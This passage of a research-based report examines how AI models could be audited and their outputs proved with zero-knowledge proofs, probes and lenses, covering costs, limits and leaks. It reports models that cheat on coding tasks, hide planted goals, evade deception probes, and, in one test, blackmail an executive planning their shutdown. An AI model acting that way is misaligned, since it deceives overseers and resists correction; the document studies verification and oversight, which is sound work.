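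However, the researchers knew which words to look for. A verifier would have to choose which words to ban without knowing what the model might be hiding, and some obvious choices would fail harmless models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" because the model had correctly recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

A lens reading may also reflect the subjects of a model's training documents. The researchers applied the lens to the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly in this model but almost never did in a comparison model. However, these words already ranked highly after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

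In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of finding planted behaviours. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An automated investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With no extra tool, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

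Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with stronger training against confessing. None of the tools was a fixed linear probe for deception, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a probe predicate would work.

It does show how much of an audit a fixed predicate would leave out. In one case, a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. The features suggested that the model had views on AI regulation, and the investigator then asked follow-up questions until it found the bias. A proof can certify the result of a chosen measurement, but not that it was the right measurement to choose. The best tool needed only the model's text, which a verifiable evaluation can cover without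 a probe.

### Will the probe work on a rival's model?

A probe that works on one model may be useless on a competitor's. A probe for Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 coefficients, while the activations of Gemma 3 4B have only 2,560 numbers. Even two models of the same size may arrange their activations differently. Suppose a rival's model computes the same function as the one in the three-number example, but with the first two numbers of the activation swapped. Its activation is (−1, 2, 3) and the reading is −1 + 8 + 6 = 13 instead of 4, so the model fails the test even though it behaves the same.

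*Rift* (2026) avoids this by describing each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 reference examples. Swapping the numbers doesn't change these similarities, and each activation has 48 of them in every model. *Rift* reports that a probe trained on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, detected deception in two models from other developers. But the results were mixed when it controlled for answer length, so the probe may partly have been detecting a difference in length between lies and honest answers.

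Fitting a new probe to each model is more dependable, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does for four open models. In its dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This rule suits a proof because the prover can check it by comparing two outputs, without any theory of what the model believes.

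A regulator could publish the questions and the fitting procedure. The developer would then prove that it used both to produce its secret probe, and prove how well the probe detected lies it had not been fitted to. With datasets the size of Kumar's, this would require proving inference on 1,200 training examples and 400 test examples. The regulator would get evidence about the rival's actual model, but only about lies the model was instructed to tell.

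### Choosing the probe after the commitment

Experiments cited by Kumar show that if a developer knows the probe in advance, training can lower the probe's readings without removing the deception. To guard against this, the verifier can choose the probe, or the questions used to fit it, only after the developer has committed to the model, as in a secure test.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a similar order to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper model. With each reply, the provider publishes a commitment to a summary of the model's internal activity. The verifier then picks random tokens and checks the summary at those tokens. In an earlier scheme, the verifier asked for internal readings only after the provider had replied, so a dishonest provider could run the advertised model just to answer the verifier.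 Liu's method detected all 17 substitutes tested and added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider handled 32 requests together. However, it isn't a zero-knowledge proof, and it tests only which model is running.

Choosing the probe late stops a developer from training against that particular probe, but it may not stop them from training against similar ones. Kumar points out that the research on this had tested only the probe used during training, so nobody knew whether a new one would still find the deception. The verifier would also need new probes for each audit, as with test questions.

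A reading can also change because training really changed the model. The J-lens researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. Removing those words from its activations undid most of the improvement. A verifier who saw only the new readings couldn't tell this kind of training from training that merely hid a problem.

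### What a low reading leaves open

A low reading doesn't show that a goal is absent. The J-lens researchers say that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might not involve the representations the lens detects. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. The model that cheated on programming tasks gave no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so a developer could truthfully have proved a low reading on those prompts.

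Researchers can estimate how often a probe misses by testing it on models with planted objectives. Suppose a probe gave a high reading on all 56 AuditBench models. If these were an independent random sample of models with harmful goals, the 95% upper bound on the share the probe misses would be about 5%. But the 56 models have only 14 different behaviours. If the probe either catches all or misses all of the models with a given behaviour, there are effectively only 14 samples, and the bound is about 19%.

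Even a probe that missed 19% of models with harmful goals would provide useful evidence. If one model in ten had a harmful goal and the probe wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a low reading would reduce the probability of a harmful goal from 10% to about 2%.

This calculation applies to a rival's model only if goals that arise naturally look like planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose harmful behaviour developed less directly. They also trained most of these models by having Llama 3.3 70B play a fictional model called PRISM-4, so the probe might have detected signs of role-play. Smith and colleagues argue more generally that a fine-tuned model's beliefs and goals are no easier to establish than an ordinary model's.

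Internal readings may be more useful for checking whether a model has recognised a test. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed such words from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A developer could prove that these words stayed out of the lens's top ranks during each test, which would give a verifier some reason to think the model had mistaken the test for real use.

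## How large a model can be covered, and at what cost?

To certify a test answer, a judge's verdict or a probe reading, a developer has to prove that a particular computation used the committed weights. The computation needed to prove one run of the network therefore largely determines which models a certificate can cover and on how many inputs. Proving has become much faster since 2024, when South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000 weights. By November 2026, a prover could process about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights.

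### What the prover spends its time on

Matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic in a language model but only a little of the proving time, because with sumcheck the prover doesn't have to prove each multiplication separately. The prover still has to commit to most of the network's intermediate values and use lookups for operations other than addition and multiplication.

*Sable* gives figures for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. The model performs roughly 130 trillion multiplications to process 4,096 tokens. The proof contains about 108 billion lookups, or one for every 1,200 multiplications. Yet lookups, commitments and small arithmetic checks on individual values make up almost all of the prover's work.

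The proof needs so many lookups partly because the prover must show that it rounded every rescaled result correctly. The prover also needs lookups for normalisation, which brings each token's activation to a standard size, and for softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions adding up to 1.

Attention also adds work that grows with the square of the text's length, because the model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million such pairs. Qwen2.5-32B scores each pair 40 times in each of its 64 layers, which gives about 21 billion scores. Each score requires one committed value and one lookup, and these lookups make up a fifth of the total. At 16,384 tokens, there are about 340 billion scores, which account for nearly half of all lookups.

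Memory sets a harder limit than time. For 16,384 tokens, the intermediate values would fill several terabytes. *Sable* stores only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes the values within each layer when it needs them. Even so, it used 72 of the 96 gigabytes on its graphics chip and ran out of memory on a text twice as long.

The integer model in *Sable* predicts text somewhat less accurately than the original. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the numbers that attention compares would recover about a third of the lost accuracy, but would multiply proving time by an estimated 1.3 at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 at 16,384.

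### Why mixture-of-experts models take less work

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The prover commits to all the experts and shows that the router chose correctly, but it only has to prove the computation for the chosen experts.

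*Sable* reports times for two models of similar size. Qwen3-32B is dense, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token.

| Length of text | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 122 s | 85 s |
| 16,384 tokens | 669 s | 266 s |

The saving is 30% on the shorter text and 60% on the longer one, although each token uses only about a tenth as many weights. One reason is that the work required for attention and for committing to the weights doesn't fall when a token uses fewer experts.

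### Published speeds

Most published speeds come from the people who built the system. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of such claims, says that one 2025 figure comes from a preprint that doesn't describe its experimental set-up, and that Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, labels its results "alpha". Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Attestable hasn't published its code, and repeats a figure from Anthropic for an earlier system, VerInf.

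| System | Model | Reported result | Tokens per second | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens on an A100 chip | 2.6 | zkLLM's paper, cited in *Sable* |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 150 s per token on one processor core | 0.007 | Preprint, cited by noze |
| VerInf (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 0.02 | Anthropic, cited by Infobae |
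| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second on an H100 chip | 53 | The company, cited by noze |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on an RTX PRO 6000 chip | 44 | *Sable* |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens on an H100 chip | 110 | Anthropic, cited in *Sable* |

The systems ran on different models and hardware, so small differences between the rows mean little. Dividing the time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, zkLLM takes about 30 trillionths of a second and FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths, roughly 50 times less. Newer chips explain part of the improvement. *Sable* is about as fast as FlashProve on dense models, but its proofs, unlike FlashProve's, don't hide the weights.

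### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at institutions including EPFL and MIT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs, besides showing users which model answered them, could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

The test model was a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives most of the figures for how it runs:

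1. The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes. Each customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment.
2. The prover processes requests at about 110 tokens a second, on one H100 with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.
3. Each request of 1,024 tokens gets a proof of about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

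The commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one to keep the weights hidden. At the reported speed, a single chip would take nearly five years to reach that limit.

The result is smaller than the figure of 400 billion weights suggests, because each token uses only about 17 billion of them. If proving time per weight used stayed the same, a dense model with 400 billion weights would reach only about 4 tokens a second. FlashProve doesn't currently handle dense models, according to Infobae.

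Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary processing on average, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than inference, so this is a large improvement.

These ratios compare proving with reading prompts, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Chips read a prompt much faster than they write a reply, because they can process all of the prompt's tokens at once. In one measurement in *Sable*, reading took about 0.3 milliseconds per token and writing took 37. The proof costs about the same for either kind of token, so the overhead would look smaller for long replies. (A busy server narrows this gap by writing many replies at once.)

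In the main benchmark, reported at 110 tokens a second, the prover runs the network over a text of 1,024 tokens, but the proof checks only the one token generated after it. Another setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice. Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed, which makes sense because one run of the network over a text produces a prediction at every position.

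The 1,024-token limit is the most serious restriction for safety testing. It is roughly 750 English words, enough for a short question and answer but not for most conversations. Another restriction is that the proof applies to an integer version of the model, whose replies can differ from those of the version customers normally use.

### The price of a test suite

Suppose a regulator wants proof of how a model like Maverick did on 10,000 tests of 1,024 tokens each. At FlashProve's speed, the sum is:

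- 10,000 × 1,024 = 10.24 million tokens.
- 10.24 million ÷ 110 ≈ 93,000 seconds, or about 26 hours on one H100.

A developer can now prove the results of a test suite with a practical amount of computation, provided that the tests are short and the model has a suitable design. Having a judge model of the same size mark the replies inside the proof would roughly double the time.

The regulator would receive about 190 gigabytes of proofs. Extra threads barely speed up checking a single proof, so it would be faster to check many proofs at once, one per thread. With enough memory, a 24-thread processor could then check them all in about two and a half hours.

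Much larger test suites are also possible. Bounding a model's failure rate at one in a billion requires 3 billion tests without a failure. Proving those results would take one H100 almost 900 years, but 10,000 H100s could do it in about a month. A large AI company could afford that, though it would have more trouble finding 3 billion realistic tests.

Proving every reply in normal use would take 72 to 94 chips to prove what one chip can read. If a provider proved only one request in a thousand, chosen at random after the replies were fixed, the extra work would be 7–9% of the work of reading the prompts. Such a sample suits claims about how often something happens, but it won't help a customer who needs to know about one particular reply.

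Large proofs are also inconvenient to send. FlashProve's proof is 19 megabytes for a few kilobytes of text, and the proofs in *Sable* are 135 megabytes or more for the 32-billion-weight model. The usual remedy is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, shorter proof that the first would pass verification. Wang (2025) builds a framework on recursive proofs in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. *Sable* estimates that a first recursive layer would add about 10% to the proving work, and that later layers could hide the weights. Only one component of this design exists so far.

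### Cheaper checks

A checker who is allowed to hold the weights doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. The checker runs the same model on the finished text and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. The fingerprints are 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and checking them takes less time than generating the reply.

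But this method can't help most customers of a secret model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that fingerprints work only if the checker has the weights, the full prompt and any random seed the provider used to pick tokens. The checker also has to decide how much difference to attribute to rounding, so a small enough change to the model could pass.

One way around the secrecy problem is to rerun the model on an isolated machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this for checking what data centres are doing. The operator commits to records of its computation, and a machine with no outside connection reruns a random sample of them. This is the plan's tentative first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative if they mature. For a long computation, including input and output, a rerun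 takes about as much computation as the original run instead of 70 times more. But the operator has to trust the isolated machine to keep the weights secret, and the verifier has to trust it to report the results correctly.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* instead adds a check to methods that already let a provider run a model on data it can't read. The check has little overhead, but the methods themselves have a lot, so the approach mainly suits customers who would have wanted the privacy anyway.

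Song, an independent researcher, applies zero-knowledge proofs to only a random sample of each computation. The provider runs its model as usual, records the intermediate values and commits to them. It then proves that a random selection of steps is correct to within rounding error.

If half of the computation is wrong, ten random checks will miss it about once in a thousand attempts. That isn't enough, because the provider uses Fiat–Shamir to derive the random choices from its own commitment. It can privately change the commitment slightly and retry until the selected checks miss the errors. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and uses 105 checks, so the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. The design samples three groups of steps separately, so it needs 315 checks in total. Lowering the detection threshold from half of the computation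 to a tenth raises that total to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

The method guarantees nothing below the threshold. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that this is acceptable because the common ways of saving money, such as serving a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation.

Random checking is much less efficient for claims about harmful behaviour. Suppose someone changes one token in a 500-token reply, or 0.2% of the tokens, and turns a safe command into a dangerous one. Reliably catching that change when the provider can retry would take about 36,000 random checks, so it would be easier to check all 500 tokens. Song explicitly excludes this kind of small tampering from the guarantee. The design also hasn't yet been shown to save time in practice. One proof for a model with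 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, which is longer than *Sable* needs to prove all 4,096 tokens on a model more than 50 times as large.

### Long agent runs

The behaviour people worry about most often involves an agent working for hours, and a long run can easily reach a million tokens. FlashProve only goes up to 1,024 tokens, while Attestable and *Sable* reach about 16,000.

The timings in *Sable* allow a rough estimate of what a million tokens would cost. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds together, while one text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. The total number of tokens is the same, so the difference comes from attention. If one part of the time grows with the length of the text and the other with its square, these figures imply about 205 seconds for the first part and 193 for the second at 16,384 tokens. A million tokens is about 64 times as long:

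- The first part becomes 64 × 205 seconds, or 3.6 hours.
- The second becomes 64² × 193 seconds, or 9.1 days.

This comes to about $560 at the $2.50 per chip-hour that *Sable* assumes. An investigator could pay that to establish what a model did in one serious incident, but a company couldn't pay it for every run. The estimate also assumes a chip with enough memory, but the existing prover fails at 32,000 tokens.

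Cutting the run into 64 separate texts would reduce the time to about seven hours. But each proof would then describe a model with no access to the text before its own piece, whereas the model in the actual run had that access. Linking the pieces to account for the earlier text would bring back most of the time spent on attention. Models in which most layers attend only to recent tokens would avoid much of that time.

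### Regions of inputs

Claims about every input in a region are much further from being provable for a large model. The largest network for which PANDA's tests proved such a claim has 2.9 million weights, and Maverick is about 140,000 times as large.

PANDA took 226 seconds on a network with 4 layers, most of them 1,024 neurons wide. If its proving time grows as CROWN's running time does, with the square of the depth and the cube of the width, a network with 120 layers of 16,384 neurons would take:

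- (120 ÷ 4)² = 900 times as long because of the depth.
- (16,384 ÷ 1,024)³ = 4,096 times as long because of the width.
- 900 × 4,096 × 226 seconds ≈ 26 years on one processor core.

In principle, 10,000 cores could do that work in a day. But this estimate treats the network as a plain stack of layers that reads one short list of numbers. A language model repeats each layer's computation at every token, and attention lets each token affect later ones. Tracing bounds between every pair of positions in a 1,024-token prompt would multiply the work by up to a million.

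All this would produce a certificate only for the neighbourhood of a single prompt, and only if the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. CROWN's bounds were already too loose to prove some true claims about two neurons. The looseness can build up much more over 120 layers, and faster hardware would not reduce it.

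## What must still be trusted or disclosed when a proof verifies?

Suppose a regulator verifies a proof that a company's committed model passed 10,000 safety tests. If the proof system is sound, the regulator can rely on that result. But the regulator mainly cares about the system customers use, which may differ from the tested model in its arithmetic, prompts or weights.

### The integer copy and the deployed model

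Chips usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because both sums round down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds up to 101. An integer copy of the model also rounds differently from the floating-point original. These discrepancies are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

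Proving the floating-point computation itself would avoid the problem, but existing methods are very slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main matrix products for one token in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B would take about 34 hours in floating point, compared with 95 seconds in integers. For all 48 layers, it would take about 67 days, compared with 76 minutes.

FlashProve therefore proves an integer version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Its developers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference against this version, without making full proofs. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A long reply has many chances to differ, so these mismatches don't mean that anyone had swapped the model. If each token matched 98% of the time, a 500-token reply would match completely only about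 once in 24,000 attempts.

A provider could solve this by serving the integer version to customers. The proof would then cover exactly what they received, but the model would be slightly less accurate. It would also always give the same reply to the same prompt, whereas most chatbots pick tokens partly at random.

The alternative is a looser matching rule that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. The assurance this gives depends on the rule's limits, and Ticong notes that passing such a check doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the rule accepts either of two tokens at 100 positions in a reply, it accepts 2¹⁰⁰ replies, and another model or a person could have chosen among them. That choice could matter a great deal if, for example, the two tokens at one position are "keep" and "delete".

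Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors don't have to treat rounding differences as noise. In the experiments, floating-point inference gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip type, software, number format, number of simultaneous requests and way of splitting the model across chips stayed the same. The only exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. An auditor with the right records could therefore demand an exact match, but would need the weights to check it.

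The regulator must also know which model the commitment belongs to. The string carries no model name, and Ticong points out that customers need to get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. FlashProve's provider must replace its commitment periodically. The new string looks unrelated to the old one, so the provider would have to prove that both commit to the same weights. Otherwise, the earlier safety certificate would no longer apply to the model in use.

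### Prompts, tools and updates

The same weights can produce very different outputs when other parts of the input change. Suppose a customer of the one-neuron network supplies the first input and the company secretly supplies the second. With the committed weights (3, −2), the customer's input of 4 produces 2 if the company's input is 5, but 10 if it is 1.

Chatbot providers similarly put hidden instructions before the customer's message. Song's design includes these instructions in the commitment, along with the rule for picking tokens. Customers then know that the provider hasn't changed the instructions since committing to them, but they don't know what they contain. A regulator could require the provider to prove that the safety tests used the same hidden instructions as the public service.

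Tools add text that nobody has committed to in advance, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. If a tool returns a message saying that the agent is working on a test server, a proof can show that the agent received this message and then deleted a directory, but not that the server was a test server. Someone who controls the tools could use false information to make a harmless model do harm, and every proof about the model would still verify.

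Song also excludes text from other models, such as summaries of the main model's reasoning, so a customer may read text that the certified model did not generate.

An agent with memory reads its earlier notes as part of each new input. Song's design links every exchange to the one before it, so the provider can't secretly rewrite the history. But if every test starts with an empty memory, the results may be weak evidence of how the agent behaves after months of accumulated notes.

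Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model needs a new commitment and the old test results no longer cover it. Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code showed that even small updates can matter. If a company updates its model every month, last year's certificate may describe a model the company no longer runs.

### Models that nobody declared

A company could prove everything a regulator asked about its declared model while secretly running another one. To rule that out, the company would have to account for every computer it controls.

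MIRI's proposal for verifying agreements between rival states tries to do this for known data centres. It works roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables record all traffic in and out of the servers, and the verifier receives only commitments to the records.
2. The verifier later picks some of the records at random.
3. The operator has to show which declared computation produced each one, inside an environment that reveals only the agreed result.

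A secret model that communicated with the outside world would leave traffic that the operator couldn't explain. The proposal focuses on a harder case, a state running an approved model for a banned purpose. According to the proposal, a system that could catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training. Guards would watch the cabling and the perimeter, and sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or acoustic signals.

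An operator might also hide extra work on a declared server by adding an unreported request to a batch, the group of requests that a chip processes together. In Cankaya's experiments, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the first request's results, but their number often changed the rounding. An exact rerun could therefore expose an unreported request. This method failed when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the number of requests then made no difference.

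Another approach checks what is in a chip's memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted, mentions a proposal for operators to prove cryptographically that they have erased the memory. If the proof is correct, the chip holds no hidden model at that moment.

All these checks require access to the hardware. A state can run anything in a data centre that nobody else knows about, and inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to find the site.

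### Could a verified proof be false?

FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic claims this protects them against quantum computers. But systems of this kind usually rely on the Fiat–Shamir technique, whose security argument assumes a perfectly random hash function, and no real hash function is perfectly random.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a cheating prover could get a standard type of proof system to accept a false result, using a computation designed around the system's hash function. Earlier examples of this failure used proof systems that researchers had built to fail. The attacker must control the computation to be proved, so a regulator should choose or review that program rather than accept whatever the prover supplies. The attack doesn't show that FlashProve or similar systems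 are broken.

Ordinary programming errors are probably a more common danger. In the one-neuron network, the input (1, 5) gives a sum of 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7, which ReLU turns into 0. Suppose the proof program computes ReLU by multiplying the sum by a hidden bit, which should be 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. The program checks that the bit is 0 or 1, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the bit matches the sign of the sum. A prover can then set the bit to 1 and produce a proof that the output is −7, which will verify even though the cryptography has no flaw.

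FlashProve's developers used Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove their protocol sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, but the verifier used in practice is a separate C++ program. Help Net Security reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to check that the Lean statements mean what the paper claims.

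Agreement on test proofs is weaker evidence about proofs that an attacker designed to fool the C++ verifier. For an important certificate, where speed matters less, a regulator could also run the Lean verifier.

The prover has no formal guarantee. This is more worrying for the company than for the regulator. Soundness is supposed to hold against any prover, even a malicious one, but zero knowledge depends on the prover masking its secrets correctly. A bug in that masking could reveal the weights even though every proof verifies.

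Mathematicians also have to check the assumptions behind a theorem. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using an AI model to translate the main theorems of another cryptographic system into Lean. This produced strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal says it doesn't replace thorough peer review. Machine-checked work can also leave out an important part of a system. Song's design comes with 696 machine-checked definitions and theorems, but the proof that its newer prover hides the weights is unfinished. That prover produced the 450-second timing.

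### What a company gives away

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. A verifier learns how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts it can choose from, which some companies treat as trade secrets. Song aims to hide most of these details behind public upper limits on size, but leaves full hiding across different types of architecture for later work.

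Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to make a proof could also leak information about the weights. For example, if proofs took slightly longer when a request used more experts, an observer could learn something about how the model assigns tokens to experts. A provider could reduce this risk by releasing proofs at fixed times, but customers would have to wait for them.

Failed proofs can leak information too. When a floating-point model disagrees with its integer copy, an honest provider may be unable to make a proof, and whether they disagree depends on the hidden activations. Suppose a rival knows that a company runs one of two models, and that on certain prompts proofs never fail for the first model but fail 1% of the time for the second. If 500 such requests all get proofs, the company is very unlikely to be running the second model, because that model would have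 had a more than 99% chance of at least one failure. Song argues that if failures depend on hidden values, any failure rate above zero will eventually reveal something this way.

The proved statement reveals information even if the proof leaks nothing else. A rival can learn how capable a model is from its certified score on a hacking test, and can trust that score more than a press release. Publishing only whether the model passed a threshold reveals less, but if a verifier can keep choosing new thresholds, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a score between 0 and 100 to within about 0.1.

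Refusing to answer can also reveal information. If a company proves that its model passed nine tests and declines to prove the tenth, people will guess that it failed. The parties could reduce this leakage by agreeing on the tests, the thresholds and the form of the answer before anyone sees a result.

### Proofs compared with other forms of oversight

A company can also use secure hardware to support a claim about its model. The chip records which program and model it has loaded, then signs the record with a secret key. This avoids most of the computation that a proof requires, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that the verifier must also trust the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attacks that extract secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current designs give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically don't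 suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

A business customer may reasonably trust a manufacturer, but rival states would find that much harder. MIRI's proposal treats even an inspected chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made the chip domestically. Zero-knowledge proofs have an advantage here because each side can check them on its own machines.

The methods answer different questions:

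| Method | What it can show | What the verifier must trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights produced a stated result | The cryptography and the checking program | Everything outside the proved computation |
| Secure hardware | A chip loaded a particular program and model | The manufacturer and its keys | Physical attacks, and very large models |
| Rerun on an isolated machine | A recorded computation gives the claimed result | The machine and the records | Missing details about chips, software or batches |
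| Network monitoring | Which traffic entered and left the servers | The monitoring devices and their guards | Sites without monitors |
| Power and other physical sensors | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | The sensors | Too coarse to identify a model reliably |
| Inspectors | How the equipment is wired and who has access to it | The inspectors | What happens inside a chip |

In its proposal, MIRI prefers reruns on isolated machines to zero-knowledge proofs for now. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. The workshop took place in May 2026, almost six months before FlashProve's release, so its assessment predates the latest speed gains.

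Those gains make proofs more competitive on cost. In its proposal, MIRI expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. With FlashProve, proving a random sample of one in 10,000 requests would add less than 1% to the computation needed to process prompts, but only for short texts and models of a suitable design.

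Even if proofs were faster, they would replace only one part of MIRI's design, the isolated machine that evaluates the records. Someone would still have to collect the records, guard the equipment and look for undeclared sites.

Random checks easily miss rare violations, so they are better at deterring violations than at stopping a particular one. Even a modest chance of detection may deter a state that would lose a valuable agreement if caught cheating. But one forbidden request could be enough to launch a cyberattack, and a sparse sample would probably miss it.

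A failed check wouldn't always mean that someone had cheated. Song aims for honest providers to fail at most about once in a million responses, which would still allow nearly 1,000 honest failures if a provider tried to prove a billion responses. If a state treated each of these as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but dismissing them all as technical faults would give cheats an excuse. MIRI's proposal therefore calls for the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until they can tell an error from deliberate cheating.
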